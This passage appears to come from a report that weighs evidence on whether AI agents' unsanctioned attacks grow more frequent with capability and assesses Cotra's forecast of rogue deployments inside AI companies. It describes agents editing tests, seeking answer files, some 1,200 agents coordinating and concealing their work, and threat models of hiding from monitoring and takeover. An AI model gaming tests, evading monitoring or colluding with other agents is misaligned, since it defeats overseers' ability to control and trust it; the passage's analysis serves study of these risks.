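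### Do attacks increase with capability?

In AISI's study, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly held back when they met practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore suggest that unsanctioned actions could become more frequent as models grow more capable, unless developers fix the underlying problem.

Two of the four comparisons between earlier and later models support this prediction, and two go against it. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, while its successor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% of runs. The rate also rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for the more capable Mythos 5, although the context limit may have lowered Opus 4.8's rate. But the rate fell from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 1% for its direct successor, Opus 5, and from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The result for Opus 4.8 therefore depends on which later model counts as its successor.

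The falls don't refute the prediction, because it applies only if the underlying problem remains. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, it was mostly because an attack was out of scope or harmful, so Anthropic may have fixed at least part of the problem. The rises don't confirm the prediction either. Järviniemi and colleagues had already seen all these rates when they suggested it, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.5 even though they, too, mostly cited scope or harm when they held back. A fair test would be to take a new model that mostly stops at obstacles, predict a higher attack rate for its successor and then measure that rate.

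### Cotra's six-month forecast

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, made the boldest forecast to come out of the 2026 incidents. Cotra wrote in a personal capacity in late August that frontier agents would probably be able to establish a rogue deployment within six months, meaning a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without the company's knowledge or consent. Cotra also thought the attack was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

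Cotra extrapolates from the difference between this incident and earlier ones. The earlier cases mostly involved one agent editing a test or finding an answer file, while this one involved about 1,200 agents working together for days. Cotra thinks another jump of that size could motivate agents to hide inside a company, interfere with its monitoring and bring later models into the group.

Some readers disagreed. One considered routes to a takeover, such as engineered pathogens, nuclear threats and robot armies, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another replied that the first reader had misread the forecast, which put only the first step, the rogue deployment, within that time. A third suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that messaging and concealment helped. If so, they would have little reason to continue a hidden operation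 after the tasks ended. This doesn't easily explain why some agents, as Cotra reports, sacrificed their own tasks to help the others, though OpenAI may have trained them to collaborate.

The disagreement is hard to settle because the forecast has little quantifiable evidence behind it. It compares two points, and "halfway to a takeover" has no unit. The second point is an incident at a single company, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its own four incidents. Cotra acknowledges misjudging the attack before the investigation, having expected a few separate breakouts and agents seeking the answer keys. This misjudgment is a good reason to take the investigators' evidence seriously, but it also shows how wrong an informed guess can be.

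The forecast's six months end in late February 2027. The forecast is about what agents will be able to do, so it could be right even if no company has found a rogue deployment by then. To check it, someone would have to give agents the opportunity to start a rogue deployment in a sealed copy of a company's systems and count how often they succeeded.
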